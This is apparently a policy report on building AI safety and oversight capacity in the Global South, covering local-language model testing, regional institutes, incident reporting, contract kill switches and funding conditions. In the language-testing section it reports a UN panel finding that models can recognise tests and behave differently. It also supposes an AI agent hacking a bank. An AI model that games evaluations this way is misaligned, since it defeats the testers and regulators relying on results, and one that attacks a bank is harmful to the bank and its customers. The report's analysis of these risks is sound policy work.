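allAfrica reports that Guterres's framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. The support would improve readiness, while the other measures mostly concern frontier risk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres's successor will be responsible for meeting the deadline.

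Support for frontier controls had grown by then. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched in September, and Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper.

### Testing models in local languages and conditions

Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. This matters to both agendas because a model with weak safeguards in a given language can help an attacker or give a patient bad advice.

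A basic test needs native speakers more than it needs computing power. They write questions as people would really ask them, put them to the model in the local language and in English, and grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. The number of questions determines how much a good result proves. If a model fails a share *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* independent questions without a single failure is:

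(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1 percent of questions has about a 5 percent chance of answering 300 of them without a failure. A clean result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model fails less than 1 percent of the time on questions of that kind. A clean result on 30 questions would rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. If two speakers each spent ten minutes on every question, 300 questions would take 100 hours of work, which almost any government could afford.

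Questions about weapons need more care because a badly protected list of them could help an attacker. A foreign safety institute could supply these questions under secure conditions and ask local speakers to adapt them. Tests that use clinic or welfare questions can stay under full local control.

Some of the people needed are already in place. IDRC describes an AI4D African Languages Lab in South Africa, where Vukosi Marivate is principal investigator, and a lab at Makerere University in Uganda. Researchers from both sit on the UN scientific panel.

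Local testing could fail in a few ways. Developers may train a model on published questions, which raises its score without making it safer, so testers should keep some questions secret. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports the UN panel's finding that models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A government that finds a fault but buys little from the developer has to either rely on the developer to fix it voluntarily or persuade neighbouring governments to complain too.

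### A regional safety institute

Few small countries could run a full testing programme. Onmanorama (2026) reports that the UN panel found that computing power, evaluation expertise and language data are concentrated where companies build AI, and that institutions for independent assessment are still at a very early stage. A regional institute could employ staff whom no member country could afford alone, and ask developers for access on behalf of all its members.

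*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-part plan: policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly safety forum under the African Union. The tests and the institute would strengthen each other, because an institute with good language tests could offer them to foreign institutes in exchange for results on biology or cyberattacks. The forum is the easiest part to set up, but it is probably the least useful to a ministry with no staff to send.

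The Caribbean has no comparable institute, but the Caribbean Telecommunications Union could sponsor one. The union, based in Trinidad, wants a structured regional framework for developing and using AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). If fifteen Caribbean governments equally shared a budget the size of the Canadian institute's, each would pay about 670,000 Canadian dollars a year, and they could start much smaller.

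The institute's mandate would matter more than its size. If the mandate covered only frontier models, it would leave out other AI systems, an omission that Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise in the existing institutes. The institute would also need authority to examine systems that members have bought, and a rule requiring it to publish the results unless there is a specific security reason not to. Member governments may resist that rule because the reports could embarrass them.

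A regional body that pays well could also hire away the only person in a ministry who understands the ministry's contracts. Two-year secondments would reduce this risk, because the specialist would return to the ministry with better skills.

The UN's capacity-building network could help with training. It has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A centre at a university can teach officials to test a model and share its methods with them. It cannot inspect a ministry without the ministry's consent or order anyone to change a system, so it could support a regional institute but not replace it.

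### Sharing incidents and the teams that respond to them

Incident response teams deal mainly with cyberattacks. Citing the World Bank, Gill said before the summit that high-income countries have 500 of these teams and low-income countries have six. By that count, most low-income countries have none.

Early warnings can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose criminals use the same method against two new banks a day for six days. The first victims report it on the first evening, a regional hub warns everyone overnight, and the other banks need one day to block the method. Four of the twelve banks are hit. If the first victims wait until the fourth evening to report it, ten are hit.

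Banks have a reason to keep quiet about failures, because customers may withdraw their money. Some Ghanaian banks blamed system maintenance when their services failed in November. A reporting law would therefore have to require prompt reports, keep the bank's name confidential at first, and penalise concealment more heavily than the failure itself. Reporting may still be too slow for the fastest attacks, such as the recent ones in India.

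Guterres also wants countries to share near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Countries need the same categories to compare them. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), from a discussion shortly before the New Delhi summit, identifies the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds, and evaluation methods as a major gap. A short form could record the model and version, what it did, who was affected, how people noticed the problem, and whether they have fixed it.

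That form would work for a wrongly cancelled ration card as well as a hacked bank, but incident teams may not count a welfare error as an incident. Unless the definition of an incident includes such errors, the shared system will serve banks much better than it serves people like Bee in Telangana. Including every minor error would make the serious ones hard to find, so a sensible rule might require a report when the same fault affects more than, say, 50 people.

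### The right to inspect, suspend and leave

At the summit, an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should, and that the power to say "no more" had to be a condition of the sale.

When a government buys an AI service, the contract can give it the right to suspend the system without penalty, and can require the supplier to hand over records in a usable format and help with the move to another product. To know when to suspend the system, the government also needs access to logs, advance notice of changes to the model, and permission for outside auditors to test it and publish their findings.

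The contract would do little in the interviewer's other case, in which a company's AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Whoever runs that agent may live elsewhere and have no contract with the Barbadian government. Cutting off the country's own access would take AI tools away from its defenders without stopping the attacker. Only the company or a government with authority over it could stop the agent, and neither could if it ran on an open-weight model. Mottley's clause therefore protects against faults in purchased systems and dependence on their suppliers, which are mostly readiness problems. It covers frontier risk only when the state itself runs the dangerous system.

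Even then, a minister will hesitate to use the switch without a substitute. If a system handles 2,000 benefit claims a day and staff can process only 500 by hand, a ten-day suspension leaves 15,000 claims unprocessed. A ministry that practises working without the system once or twice a year will discover such a shortfall before an emergency. It will also be better prepared if a foreign government orders the supplier to stop the service, as happened with Anthropic's models in June.

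Small buyers have little bargaining power alone, but they can agree on one set of contract clauses and buy together. Fifteen governments that each spend $400,000 a year would together offer a supplier $6 million a year. Macron's idea of requiring companies to accept safety principles before they enter a market follows the same logic, though it works only if the supplier wants to enter. The shared clauses should also be short enough for a local start-up to meet, since it may be the only supplier that knows the local language.

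### Watching the labour market

Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations, told the Geneva Dialogue, "People don’t want better AI, they want better jobs," according to eTrade for all. Governments need regular hiring figures to tell whether people are getting better jobs, and small countries have a statistical reason to collect those figures jointly.

If a country's call centres normally hire 300 people a quarter, and hires are independent of each other, chance alone will typically move that number by about 17, the square root of 300. A fall of 30, or 10 percent, could easily be noise. If ten similar countries combine their data, they expect 3,000 hires and a typical variation of about 55, so a 10 percent fall, or 300 hires, would be a clear signal. Real hiring varies more because a single large employer can open or close an office, but pooling still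 helps.

Labour-market monitoring is only weakly linked to frontier risk. A sudden fall in hiring across several countries might show that AI agents have become able to do whole jobs, which safety researchers would want to know, but they could learn this sooner by testing the agents. The monitoring is worth paying for because it helps workers and labour ministries, and calling it a safety measure adds little to the case for it.

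### A small state with ten specialists

Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister for innovation, has warned that access to AI will mean little to small islands that lack the capacity to use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). A hypothetical island state of 300,000 people has ten AI and security specialists in its whole government and nine similar neighbours willing to cooperate.

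A country with ten specialists should pool some of its work, such as incident response, with other states. Keeping a single desk staffed day and night takes five people, or half of those specialists, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person working 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them. If ten states share the desk, each contributes half a post.

| Work | Posts | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
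| Contracts and checks on the government's own systems | 3 | At home |
| Complaints and correction | 2 | At home |
| Incident response during working hours | 2 | At home |
| Day-and-night incident desk | 0.5 | Regional |
| Language testing | 1 | Speakers at home, methods and analysis regional |
| Labour-market data | 0.5 | Collected at home, analysed regionally |
| Reading tests of dangerous abilities | 0.5 | Foreign institutes do the testing |
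| International meetings | 0.5 | Regional delegate where possible |

Seven of the ten posts stay in the home country because the work requires legal authority over local offices or knowledge of how they operate. A neighbouring country cannot, for example, order the welfare department to reverse a decision. By contrast, a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen hardly depends on which island the user lives on, so repeating that test on each island would waste scarce staff.

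Suppose the health ministry wants to buy an assistant, built on a frontier model, that advises clinic staff on doses and referrals in English and the local creole. The specialist who reads foreign test reports checks that a British institute tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports Guterres's argument in Geneva that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align on testing and responsibility, but the British results apply only to what the institute tested. The UN panel also found that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, so the state should treat the British report as useful evidence, not a guarantee.

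The regional institute then asks the assistant 300 medical questions in each language. It gets three wrong in English and 12 in creole. If the true error rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 20. If the clinics handle 20,000 consultations a year in each language and the assistant makes errors at the same rates as in the test, it will give wrong advice about 200 times a year in English and 800 times in creole.

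The ministry could use the assistant only in English, but then patients who speak mainly creole would get nothing from it. Alternatively, a nurse could confirm every piece of advice given in creole. At three minutes each, 20,000 checks would take 1,000 hours, a little over half of one nurse's working year. That seems worthwhile if the assistant saves more time elsewhere. The ministry hires the nurse and gives the supplier 90 days to bring the creole error rate down to the English one. If the supplier fails, the ministry has the right to suspend the service.

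Six months later the supplier updates the model, and nurses notice several dangerous doses in one week and report them to the home team. The team suspends the assistant and puts the clinics back on their printed dosing charts. The regional desk warns the other states that use the same product. The British tests would not have caught this, since they were run on the earlier version and their questions were about pathogens.

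The plan is fragile. If two specialists leave for better-paid jobs, the state loses a fifth of its capacity, and one person on the regional desk could not handle attacks on several members at once. The neighbours also have to keep paying in years when nothing goes wrong. But the state would be worse off if it had its ten people run a small frontier-testing laboratory and left its contracts to the suppliers.

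### Would joint programmes let developers off lightly?

A critic could object that combining the agendas lets everyone choose the easier half. Training courses and language tests cost a leading company far less than delaying a profitable model or opening it to independent testers. In a video shown at Bridgetown, Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Microsoft would earn money from that spread. If governments count its training programmes as a contribution to safety, the company gains credit without accepting any limit on what it develops.

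The AI summits give this objection some support, since their promises became less specific as the summits took on more subjects. The same tendency appeared in Bridgetown, where Guterres said that AI models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety, but the request reported from the Call to Action is for investment in poorer countries. Talks on his framework could also shift towards support for capacity, because governments will find it easier to agree on that than on independent evaluation of the most advanced models.

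However, Mottley's demands would be hard on developers, who would have to pay for damage done by their agents and accept that a buyer can switch those agents off. Local institutions also produce evidence that companies do not control. A regional body that publishes a model's failures in ten languages gives the developer a reason to fix them and other governments a reason to doubt the developer's assurances.

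Evidence from local tests cannot replace oversight where the companies are based. Testing a model in creole at a clinic, for example, will not show whether a laboratory in California protects its most dangerous model from theft. Governments could therefore include two separate sets of obligations in any joint agreement, each with its own deadlines and funding. One would cover what developers must do before and after they release a model, and the other what governments and donors must provide to the countries that use it. Funding training courses would then not excuse a company from giving testers access on time.

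## Who would pay, and on what conditions?

The largest sums announced for AI in developing countries are mostly targets, and the money already committed goes mainly to computing, training and services, with very little for inspectors or appeals. Development banks and donors could change this at modest cost by refusing to fund an AI system unless someone independent examines it and publishes the findings. That would work best in the poorest countries and worst in countries such as Brazil and India, which have large AI budgets of their own. Poorer countries also have few ways to make frontier developers pay, although those companies have plenty of money.

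| Source of money | Sum sought | Sum committed | Who controls it | Main incentive problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | No reported pledges | A proposed committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients | Each donor can wait for the others |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | No published breakdown | Unclear | Investors prefer projects that earn a return |
| Regional chip pools | No figure | No reported pledges | Undecided | Members compete for busy periods and pay for idle ones |
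| Companies and foundations | $2.5 billion for the largest programme | About $1.1 billion across three programmes, not all for poorer countries | The donors | Free services can tie users to one supplier |
| Chinese offers | No figure | No published total | China and partner governments | Suppliers gain from dependence |
| American offers | No overall figure | Up to $150 million planned in one programme | The US government | Suppliers gain from dependence |
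| National budgets | About $4.25 billion in Brazil by 2028 | Less than 0.5 percent of that for oversight | National governments | Ministries have little reason to fund their critics |

### The UN Global Fund

António Guterres set out a design for the fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would give every country a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and AI models, along with a national AI strategy. He suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a first group of countries up one level on a five-level scale within two to four years.

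Guterres later settled on $3 billion for the fund, which he told the New Delhi summit was less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The fund was one of three ideas from the UN's advisory body on AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the General Assembly acted on the other two, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The United Nations' progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists a completed milestone for the fund, but it was only the delivery of Guterres's report.

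If donors paid the full $3 billion and the fund split it equally over four years among the 92 countries that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states, each would get about $8 million a year. That would be enough for a substantial inspectorate in many of them, but the fund might reward other things. Guterres wants to tie some payments to results, and for a related scheme he suggests milestones such as a minimum amount of computing power, a set number of trained AI professionals, or a finished national strategy. A government could reach all three without correcting any wrong welfare decisions, so a better milestone would be the share of complaints that officials settle within 60 days.

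In a debt swap, a related scheme, a creditor cancels debt if the government spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. The swap brings in no new cash. If a government was unlikely to repay $100 million anyway, cancelling that debt frees little money, and the government might have to take the $100 million for AI from its budget for clinics.

Guterres also cites two precedents from global health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, linking payments to targets. That total shows a pooled fund can grow large, but it doesn't show how much the targets improved health. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, raised money faster with bonds. Governments made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi could spend the proceeds immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first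 five years. But such bonds only bring forward money that donors have already pledged, and the AI fund has no pledges to borrow against.

### How real is the $60 billion African fund?

The Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, skills and AI companies. A few months later, the United Nations report listed it among new funding announcements, which were often still preliminary. Several did not clearly identify where the money would come from, but the report does not say which. In September 2025, the South Centre's *SC Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) described an "AI for Africa Fund" as still being explored, though this may be a different fund.

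The size of the African target, $60 billion, is another reason for doubt. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate all dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, and the target is at least a hundred times that. Rethink Priorities calculated an annual average less than a tenth of their estimate, probably because the two count different kinds of spending over different periods. On either figure, donors alone could not supply the $60 billion soon.

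Private investors might supply some of the $60 billion, but they need a return. They could get one from a data centre, which charges its customers, but not from a tribunal that hears complaints about algorithms. The full amount could therefore arrive and still do little for institutional readiness. It would also leave out 48 vulnerable countries in other regions, and the UN report says recent announcements might not cover them either.

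### Shared chips and donated services

According to Xinhua, governments, companies and philanthropies would work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through the regional chip pools proposed in Bridgetown. Mills cites Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 AI chips.

Doubling that number might be fairly cheap. Suppose 1,000 chips and their servers cost $40 million and last five years, and electricity and staff cost $4 million a year. The pool would cost $12 million a year. If the chips were always in use, an hour on one chip would cost about $1.40. If members used them only 30 percent of the time, each hour of use would cost about $4.60, and renting might be cheaper.

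A pool also needs rules about who goes first when several members have the same deadline, and a guarantee that the host country cannot cut off the others. Currency is another problem, because cloud companies often charge in dollars. Chatham House describes an African "AI factory" initiative that prices its services in local currencies. That protects a Ghanaian start-up from higher bills when the cedi falls, but the initiative bears the loss.

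Companies and foundations have committed more definite sums. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. The total includes grants, usage credits and technical support. A dollar of credits costs a company less than a dollar if it normally charges more for its service than it spends to run it.

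Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the partnership's aims but worry that many services will depend on one company's model, be judged by that company's benchmarks, and face an uncertain future when the credits end. They suggest paying for independent evaluation and for testing tools that work with any model.

Foundations avoid some of these conflicts of interest. Current AI hopes to grow from its initial $400 million to $2.5 billion over five years, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million, also over five years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the grants so far have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, AI literacy and community work. To their knowledge, neither programme requires independent evaluation of the AI systems it funds.

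### Chinese and American offers

Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Most of the signatories are low- or middle-income countries. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes China's wider offer as combining training and infrastructure with a bid for more influence over global governance.

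Part of the appeal is that China talks about development first. At the Shanghai conference where countries signed the agreement, the former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." China's offer also contrasts with American export controls. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that such controls make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, so they were unlikely to defend the controls.

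The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It has 24 signatories, including Argentina, Costa Rica and Panama. In July the State Department invited bids for about three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, with a combined maximum of $150 million. The money would pay for a system that certifies and tracks shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports. The system may speed up trade, but it will not help a labour ministry. The loans and technical help that American officials promoted in New Delhi could be worth much more to buyers of American AI, although no total is available.

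Both governments gain when a country adopts their suppliers' technology, because switching later is expensive. A country with two offers can bargain, perhaps by asking each side for the right to inspect what it buys. But a minister who dislikes a development bank's conditions can turn to a supplier that sets none.

### An audit as a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition for AI projects in the Global South. They want development banks, aid agencies and foundations to start doing so. The Inter-American Development Bank set a modest precedent in 2020, when it commissioned an ethics screening of AI projects that were candidates for expansion funding during the pandemic. It later adopted the method as a standing internal check.

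Under this proposal, the system's budget would include the audit, so nobody would have to find the money later. If 3 percent of a $20 million welfare project went to evaluation, the auditors would have $600,000. The donor would pay if the project were funded by a grant, but a government that took a loan would eventually have to repay the money, and might reasonably resent borrowing to have itself inspected. Lenders could avoid this by paying for audits with grants.

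Who hires the auditor also matters. An auditor chosen by the ministry may be lenient in the hope of more work, and bank staff who approved the project may not want to hear that it failed. A separate office could choose the auditor from a list of qualified candidates, including local ones.

Auditors would start during the system's design and continue after its launch, and they would look more closely at systems with more power over people. Before any caseworker in the Latin American child-welfare case received an alert, auditors could have questioned what the model predicted. The funder might spend a quarter of the $600,000 before launch, half over the next two years, and the rest on checking whether the ministry had made the recommended changes.

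The contract, signed before anyone knew the results, would guarantee publication. This is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because officials have kept more than one audit private. Besides the child-welfare audit, Eticas audited a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies, using records of more than 25,000 people, and that report also remains unpublished. A ministry would need perhaps 60 days to remove personal data and security details. The funder could withhold the last 10 percent of its money, or $2 million, until the report came out.

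The proposal's biggest weakness is that its conditions do not include a right to challenge a system, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard want communities and local experts to help judge its effects. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who say the Bank harmed them by breaking its own policies. However, the Bank's Environmental and Social Framework does not mention AI, so a family that an algorithm wrongly scored would have to rely on a more general rule. A better contract would let affected people submit evidence to the auditor and require the ministry to answer it in writing.

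### Do funding conditions work, and do they limit sovereignty?

Conditions tend to work when they require something specific and the funder is willing to withhold money. When research funders made grant payments depend on free public access to the resulting papers, compliance rose above 80 percent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also point to the Equator Principles of 2003, under which banks require borrowers to assess a project's environmental and social impact. They credit these rules with creating a new profession and giving communities some recourse, but do not measure how much harm the rules prevented.

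Openness can also change people's views on whether something works. Among large, publicly funded American heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 percent before researchers had to register trials to 8 percent afterwards. Treatments and research methods also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole fall. Still, ministries that have seen only suppliers' figures should expect greater openness to reveal some disappointing results.

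Conditions on loans to governments have a worse reputation. In the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank often required spending cuts or privatisation. Critics objected that foreign officials were making choices that belonged to national governments, and some borrowers abandoned the reforms once they had the money. An audit condition is much narrower, since it requires a government to find out what its software does but not to change its welfare policy. It still gives the funder some power, especially if the funder also decides what error rate is acceptable.

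The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for countries to keep "policy space" for rules that suit local conditions, but also for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". Governments may therefore object less to audits than to foreign standards. As a compromise, a funder could let the country set the standard, provided that the auditor publishes the results measured against it.

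Donors would also be more persuasive if they followed the same rule at home. Galdon Clavell analysed two decades of European Union research funding and found that fewer than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics.

The larger weakness is that the condition covers only systems that outsiders fund. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say a few institutions back most of the consequential AI in the Global South, but their own figures give reason to doubt this for large countries. Brazil's plan averages about $850 million a year, more than their highest estimate for all dedicated development funding for AI. A donor's clause would not apply to a system that Brazil buys with its own taxes. Raising the oversight share of Brazil's plan to 1 percent would provide about $42 million, at least twice the present amount, without needing a foreign lender.

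### Liability, levies and benefit-sharing

Mottley said in Bridgetown that a frontier company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, allAfrica reports. To collect, the bank would have to trace the agent, prove the company was at fault, find a court with authority over the company, and enforce the judgment. If the bank lost $10 million and had a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each step, it could expect to recover $625,000 before legal fees. The company would have far too little financial reason to prevent the attack.

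Governments could make some of these steps easier. Strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if nobody proves it was careless, would double the bank's expected recovery to $1.25 million. Compulsory insurance could double it again by ensuring that money was available. Laws in the countries where developers are based would be the most useful, because a company can avoid doing business in Barbados more easily than it can leave the United States. Liability is harder to justify when criminals have altered an open-weight model that its developer no longer controls.

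A levy would raise money without waiting for harm. Under Guterres's voluntary version, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion in one year, the scheme would have to cover between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. At that rate, about $130 million a year, the AI fund would need some 23 years to reach its target. Airline passengers also have to pay the charge, whereas a company could leave a voluntary scheme whenever its profits fell or its rivals refused to join.

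Companies can share benefits without paying cash. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests open licences with safeguards, shared pools of patents, and copyright exceptions that make research and adaptation cheaper. These would help a Kenyan university that already had engineers and computing power more than a ministry that had neither, and a patent pool would not oblige a company to release a model it keeps secret. A smaller request might be more useful to the ministry. Companies could give a regional institute a fixed amount of free access each year to test the models its members are thinking of buying.
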